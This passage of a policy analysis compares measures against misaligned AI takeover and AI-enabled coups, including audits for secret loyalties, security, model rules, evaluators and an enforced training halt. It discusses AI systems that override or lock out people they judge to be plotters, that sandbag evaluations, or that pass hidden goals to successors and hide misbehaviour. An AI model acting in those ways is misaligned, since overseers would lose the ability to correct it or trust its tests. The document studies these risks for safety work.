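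The allowance also depends on the starting estimates. Davidson's 10% estimate for misaligned takeover and the 11% h implied by his coup estimate give an allowance of 2.2 points for a one-fifth cut in h, at a weight of 1. Replacing his 10% with Shlegeris's 35% lowers the allowance to 1.6 points.

### The exchange under the coup report

A reader who replied to Forethought's announcement of its coup report thought that a coup could prevent an AI takeover, which implies that preventing coups could make an AI takeover more likely. Finnveden disputed part of this argument and expected the effect on AI takeover risk to vary a lot between anti-coup measures. His example of a favourable effect was a government that demands many more alignment audits because it fears a human-led coup.

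Davidson conceded that his case for working on coup prevention at a weight of 0.1 had assumed no side effects, but he didn't think coup prevention typically raises the risk of AI takeover. One general argument he gave is that the prospect of ruling or being ruled gives everyone more reason to race, which the race models also imply. Another is that a misaligned AI could gain influence by offering power to greedy people, a divide-and-rule strategy that Davidson believes helped the conquistadors, and safeguards against illegitimate power-seeking would make this harder. He also cited the reckless steps, listed earlier, that a plotter would take with AI.

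In his view, alignment audits, security against tampering and guardrails each reduce both risks. He said the same of clear rules for what AI may do in government and the armed forces, because a plotter or a misaligned system could exploit vague ones. Measures that stop insiders from planting loyalties in AI systems would also make it harder for a misaligned AI, or people it had manipulated, to pass its goals to the next generation of systems. He was less sure about transparency, because someone who trusts one lab to win the race and solve alignment might prefer to leave that lab alone. He guessed that a single centralised project would raise the risk of human takeover and lower the risk of misalignment.

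Davidson's list answers only part of the objection, because it covers how each measure affects AI systems but not the longer exposure to AI takeover in futures that avoid a coup. In the hazard-rate example, the objection is strongest if a power grab ends all takeover risk. Halving the rate of grabs then lowers the probability of human rule after 20 years from 15.0% to 7.9% and raises the probability of misaligned AI control from 30.1% to 31.5%. With a weight of 0.1 on human rule, expected harm rises by about 0.007, so the objection holds in this case.

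However, expected harm returns to where it started if the measure that halves power grabs also lowers the yearly rate of misaligned takeover by about 3%, from 2% to just under 1.95%. Audits or security good enough to halve the rate of coups would plausibly lower it by that much. The objection therefore fails against most of the measures Davidson listed, even on assumptions that favour it. It still applies to measures that stop plotters without making AI any safer, such as a law that only increases the punishment for treason.

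His list is also selective, consisting mostly of measures that people already favoured for both reasons. Fear of coups could motivate other measures. For example, a government worried about one dominant lab might help several rivals catch up, which would lower h but could raise m through racing.

Another commenter suggested that leaders might respond to the threat by installing allies to supervise the labs, or by speeding up the race with China, so that any coup would favour their own side. Someone replied that only a tiny group can win that way, so leaders do better to join everyone else in preventing coups. The commenter agreed, but noted that both superpowers in the Cold War kept supporting dictators whose loyalty was doubtful.

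### Audits for hidden goals and secret loyalties

Audits can catch both planted and accidental goals, so they should lower both m and h. In the fast/slow example, an audit that cuts only m by a tenth lowers total risk by 1.9 percentage points. If auditors also look for planted loyalties and cut h by a tenth, total risk falls by 3.1 points.

Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and its training code. The data and code matter most for detecting secret loyalties, because anyone planting a loyalty has to change something in them, whereas a goal that arises by accident may leave no trace outside the model. An audit programme designed only to find accidental misalignment could therefore neglect the data and code that would expose a plot.

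It is uncertain whether auditors can keep up with better systems. In one experiment, non-experts working with an AI model did better than either the non-experts or the model alone, which suggests that weak supervisors with AI assistants might be able to oversee stronger models. Finnveden thinks this happened because people and AI currently have complementary skills, and he sees no reason for the advantage of working together to last once AI is better at everything. One proposal for supervising superhuman AI is to use AI overseers that have more computing power than the system they check. He thinks the experiment provides little evidence about whether this would work. If this is the only way to supervise superhuman AI, an outside auditor without a large supply of chips can't audit a leading project.

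Audits could also do harm by reassuring people too much. Suppose one in ten AI systems has a hidden goal and auditors catch 30% of these. Without audits, officials would deploy 100 systems, ten of them with hidden goals. If audits make officials confident enough to consider 150 systems, 15 have hidden goals, of which auditors catch 4.5 on average and 10.5 are deployed.

Hadshar raised a different problem in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi. A well-meaning company might give its systems a secret loyalty so that it could deactivate them if a government used them to seize power. Audits that prevent secret loyalties would remove this check on the government. Government oversight of the labs has the same drawback, because it makes a coup by a lab harder but gives officials more room to abuse their position.

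A model of h should therefore have a separate term for each kind of plotter. Suppose h is 10%, with six percentage points from company leaders and four from heads of state. If audits halve the risk from company leaders but raise the risk from heads of state by half, h falls to 9%. A modeller who counted only the audits' effect on company leaders would have predicted 7%.

### Security against tampering and security against theft

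Information security protects models against both tampering and theft, and these protections affect h differently. Protection against tampering prevents secret changes to a model's weights, training data or code. It lowers both risks, because a plotter can't secretly make a model loyal to them and a misaligned system that helps build its successor can't secretly pass on its goals. Protection against theft stops outsiders from copying the model. This keeps rivals further behind, which gives the leader more time for safety work but also more unchecked power.

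Theft also matters for h because a thief could use a stolen model to seize power. One commenter on the coup report was as worried about hackers as about company leaders. A hacker could gain an AI workforce by impersonating a trusted insider or secretly altering the training code. Even if a lab trusts only a few people, many more outsiders may be able to attack it.

Forethought asks for security that would hold even against senior executives, which is unusual because executives normally appoint the people who run security. It also expects some executives or officials to cite security as a reason to keep the most capable models to themselves. A company could then improve its protection against theft while shutting out the colleagues who would have noticed tampering. Rules that require several people to approve each change would avoid this, because more people would see what happens to the model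 without any of them getting a copy.

The effect on tampering is among the easier to predict because, once the controls are in place, it doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions. The effect of better protection against theft depends on how the leader uses its lead.

### Rules against helping with coups

A model specification describes how a developer wants its models to behave. Forethought recommends that specifications require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. It also recommends that systems doing AI research refuse to bypass security or insert secret loyalties. If they refused, a chief executive who had replaced human researchers with AI would still need accomplices to plant a secret loyalty in the next generation of models. Forethought wants similar rules in the terms of service for government contracts, and wants several independent groups to test whether models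 follow them.

These rules should lower h. Their effect on m depends on how far a system would go to uphold them, which commenters on the coup report debated. One wanted AI that has some notion of a good purpose and resists attempts to subvert it. Another objected that people couldn't correct such a system if its values turned out to be terrible. Many people will disagree with any set of values, so a system determined to enforce its own would probably start by taking over.

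The first commenter answered that some values are still needed, and described them as an extension of training a model not to help build a bomb. But the commenter accepted that as models get smarter and have to withstand more elaborate attempts at subversion, training them to refuse instils broader values. In the commenter's view, this eventually becomes unsafe without better ways to teach those values.

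A model that only refuses adds little to m, because people can still retrain it or switch it off. A model that resists, for example by locking a suspected plotter out of the company's servers, would lower h further. But it would also have a reason to override the people in charge whenever it judged them, perhaps wrongly, to be plotters.

A rule against helping with coups works only if the model can recognise a coup. Hadshar describes a future in which US elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with biased AI from large technology companies. Voters pick whoever offers the best state handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what people believe. A model could help with every step without receiving a request that looks like a coup.

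Forethought acknowledges that powerful leaders might also remove the rules. It answers that a leader acting alone cannot remove some measures, including government oversight and terms of service that developers enforce by technical means. Leaders may also not consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. Even the most powerful leaders have some reason to accept the rules today, because none of them knows who will be able to seize power later.

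### Models without safeguards

Developers also train "helpful-only" models, which carry out requests that the public version would refuse. Anyone inside the company who can use one doesn't need to get around the public version's rules. Forethought therefore recommends strong security against unauthorised access to these models.

One reader asked why developers should make helpful-only models at all, since they could teach a model its purposes early in training and never produce a version without them. Someone replied that this was plausible. Developers could build models that are very useful internally but still refuse some requests, and remove the refusals only for particular safety tests, deleting those weights afterwards. These tests are the main reason not to ban helpful-only models completely, because testers can't measure how well a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to help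 with one.

Limits on these models should lower h and slightly lower m, because fewer unguarded copies would exist and their use would be easier to monitor. The limits would backfire if they covered researchers but exempted executives, because executives would then have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

### Sharing capabilities with independent bodies

Forethought recommends that developers share their capabilities with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has the best AI to itself. Hadshar would extend access to frontier models beyond the executive branch to legislators, judges and investigative journalists. If their AI is as good as the project's, they have a better chance of noticing a plot.

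Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI systems from several suppliers and not let any one person direct enough of them to stage a coup. Historically, a few battalions have been enough if the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Using several suppliers helps only if the units with different systems are able and willing to intervene.

Sharing one company's model with everybody could make things worse, because a hidden goal in that model would then be present in every institution meant to check the others. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal. If a legislature, a court and an army all use the same model, there is a 10% chance that all three are compromised. If each uses a model from a different developer, and hidden goals arise independently, the chance is 0.1%.

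In spring 2026, Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release, partly because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to partners including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase so that they could repair their own systems before similar models spread. Better defences should make it harder for people plotting to seize power, or a misaligned AI, to take over infrastructure by hacking. But a private company decided who received this protection, without agreed public criteria. This power doesn't last long if other developers catch up quickly, but someone gains it again with each new leap in capability.

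The effect on m is hard to predict because wider access also gives thieves more targets and may help rivals catch up. Sharing safety research poses a similar choice. Some findings make AI more useful to people who would misuse it, so developers might share them only with groups that work on reducing risk, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. This would limit misuse but leave fewer people able to check the developers' claims.

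### Outside evaluators inside companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

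Evaluators who work inside a company can see models that it never releases. Both risks can grow while a model is still internal. Months before outsiders could test anything, a misaligned system might do research on its successor, or an executive might order the system to plant a loyalty in that successor. An evaluator who arrives just before release might see only the finished model.

To lower m, the evaluators mainly need access to the models and permission to publish or report problems. To lower h, they would also need someone outside the company to report to, and they would need to see how the company's leaders use its internal systems, which executives have more reason to resist. If the evaluators report only to the executive branch, the head of state learns which company has the most powerful systems and what those systems can do, while legislators and the public do not. Reporting to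 several bodies would reduce this problem.

Evaluators might also underestimate a model's abilities if it deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Finnveden expects sandbagging to be a greater problem when people can't reliably recognise good performance, when they have few training examples, and when the model learns slowly from each one. Planning a coup probably fits these conditions better than writing software does, so tests may be least reliable for the abilities that matter most to h.

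As of early October 2026, the pledges are less than a month old, so there is no record yet of what evaluators found or whether a company acted on it. Because the pledges are voluntary, an evaluator who needs the company's permission to stay might hesitate to embarrass it, and the company could end the arrangement just when an outsider would be most useful. Laws guaranteeing access would remove this weakness but would also give the government that chose the evaluators more influence over the company.

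### Public information and forecasting

Hadshar leans towards measures that help society see what is happening, though she thinks researchers understand the problem too poorly to be confident about priorities. Her examples are public AI tools for checking facts and making forecasts, access to frontier AI for journalists and the branches of government that check the executive, and transparency about what companies and governments can do and the deals they make. She would also distribute computing power more widely.

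Hadshar thinks these measures help across scenarios because a power grab, a slow economic takeover and manipulation of public debate all become easier when people can't see them. Auditing for secret loyalties, by contrast, helps with one type of plot and may move power from companies to governments. The comparison partly reflects her concern about concentration that happens without a seizure, which h does not cover. A modeller who counts only power grabs should give the broader measures less credit than she does, but they would still make grabs harder to conceal.

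They should also lower m a little. Better forecasts and more open companies would help people notice that AI systems were misbehaving and agree on what to do. But using these tools means depending on AI. Hadshar expects events and information to move so fast that people will have to rely on AI to filter them. If the filters are terrible, people may stop using them, which would avoid some of the worst outcomes. She worries that the filters will instead be biased but useful enough that people can't coordinate to give them up. A misaligned system that provided such a filter would be well placed to hide its own misbehaviour.

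Tools that help citizens organise could also help plotters. But cheap public tools probably help a large, scattered majority more, because plotters can already hire staff and coordinate in private.

### Slowing development and controlling exports

A slower takeoff lowered both m and h in the earlier calculation, so slowing down is one of the few measures without an obvious trade-off. Davidson argues that if evidence of misalignment is too weak to persuade governments to slow AI down, the risk of coups might persuade them instead, which could achieve many of the same goals.

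The benefit depends on who slows down. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. A country that pauses alone also uses up its lead, which lowers h at home but passes the leading position to somebody who chose not to pause.

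Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment slow other countries and lengthen the lead of whoever already has the chips. This can lower the chance that a foreign autocrat uses AI to entrench his rule, but raise the chance of a power grab in the leading country. In the lead-size example, lengthening the lead from 3 months to 12 raises total risk from 0.470 to 0.493. If the leader spends none of the extra time on safety, m stays at 0.39 and total risk rises to 0.62.

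Controls can also increase a rival's fear of domination, and in race models this fear leads the rival to take more risks. Some supporters of the controls pair them with promises to share the benefits of AI, which might reduce the fear, but only if the excluded country believes them. Controls could therefore raise or lower m, and the sign of their effect on h depends on whether the modeller counts power grabs in one country or everywhere.

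Export controls can be useful even without a lead, because an agreement to slow down needs some way to stop countries outside it from buying enough chips to overtake its members.

### The power to enforce a halt

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose stopping progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. The lower limit is far below recent practice, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

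The coalition would also restrict research, because the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that trend continued, a run below the monitored threshold could, after a little over four years, produce a model as capable as one the coalition prohibits today. Chip limits alone would therefore fail unless officials kept lowering them, eventually to the level of consumer computers.

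Enforcing all of this takes a great deal of power. Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025. Officials would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to find forbidden work. If a country refused to stop, members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt its project in other ways.

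Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the current path carries far more risk of authoritarianism than a halt. In their view, if a company builds an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. They argue that a halt would prevent this and leave time to build institutions. To limit abuse by the enforcers, they propose shared control among several states, narrow legal authority and transparency.

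The case for a halt requires much less trust in the enforcers than the claim that a halt also reduces authoritarianism. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a halt lowers m and the chance of an ordinary power grab to 0.05 each, but the enforcers use their authority to seize power with probability x. Compared with the fast/slow example, the halt lowers total risk if x is below about 29%, but it lowers the risk of power grabs only if x is below about 7%.

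Enforcing a halt on AI training doesn't necessarily give the enforcers the most dangerous kind of power. They can stop other people from training AI, but they don't have a superintelligence either, so they still depend on officials and soldiers who could refuse orders. The danger grows if a member state runs the monitored data centres, because it could resume training before anyone else. Inspectors from rival states are a better safeguard than a single inspectorate because they have a strong incentive to report violations. Scher and colleagues support separate verification by the United States and China mainly because the two don't trust each other, and that distrust would also make it harder for either to cheat in secret.

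The same two countries would initially make up the agreement's executive council, which the proposal keeps small so that it can change the rules quickly. A council of two is vulnerable to collusion. Hadshar worries that states might one day use AI to enforce permanent deals to divide the world's resources between them. More members would make such a deal harder to reach, but would also make it harder to respond to a sudden advance in algorithms.

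Some designs for a halt need less policing. Tamper-resistant devices on chips could let owners run existing models with fewer inspections, though whoever controlled those devices would gain a new way to control everyone else's computing. If existing chips were destroyed and the supply chain shut down, a country would need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give inspectors longer to notice. This would also mean losing useful AI, and Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips.

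Possible conditions for ending a halt include years of success in alignment research and a globally monitored project that proceeds with caution. The question of who controls the most capable AI would return when the halt ended. Hadshar is sceptical of putting all AI development in one institution, and she and MacAskill prefer an international body that contracts with several competing developers. The body could withhold permission from all of them, but it would need at least one developer's cooperation to misuse the AI.

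### Likely signs and confidence

Nobody has measured how much any of these interventions changes m or h. The confidence ratings are judgments about the direction of each effect, based on the mechanisms and the limited evidence for each intervention.

| Measure | Effect on m | Effect on h | Confidence | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden goals and loyalties | Lowers | Lowers | Moderate | Auditors have weaker AI; a pass leads to hasty deployment |
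| Security against tampering | Lowers | Lowers | Fairly high | Executives are exempt |
| Security against theft | Lowers if the leader uses its lead for safety | Probably raises | Low | A thief is more dangerous than the leader |
| Rules against helping with coups | Little change | Lowers | Moderate for h, low for m | Systems resist correction; leaders retrain them |
| Limits on models without safeguards | Slightly lowers | Lowers | Moderate | Only executives keep access |
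| Sharing capabilities with independent bodies | Unclear | Lowers | Moderate for h, low for m | Every body uses the same flawed model |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Lowers | Lowers if they can see how leaders use AI | Moderate for m, low for h | Evaluators depend on the company's goodwill |
| Public information and forecasting tools | Slightly lowers | Lowers | Low to moderate | The tools are biased or misaligned |
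| Slowing development jointly | Lowers | Lowers | Moderate | The agreement collapses and progress rebounds |
| Export controls | Unclear | Raises in the leading country, may lower elsewhere | Low | The leader shares control of its AI; rivals race harder |
| An enforced international halt | Lowers | Unclear | Moderate for m, low for h | Enforcers abuse their authority; a secret project succeeds |
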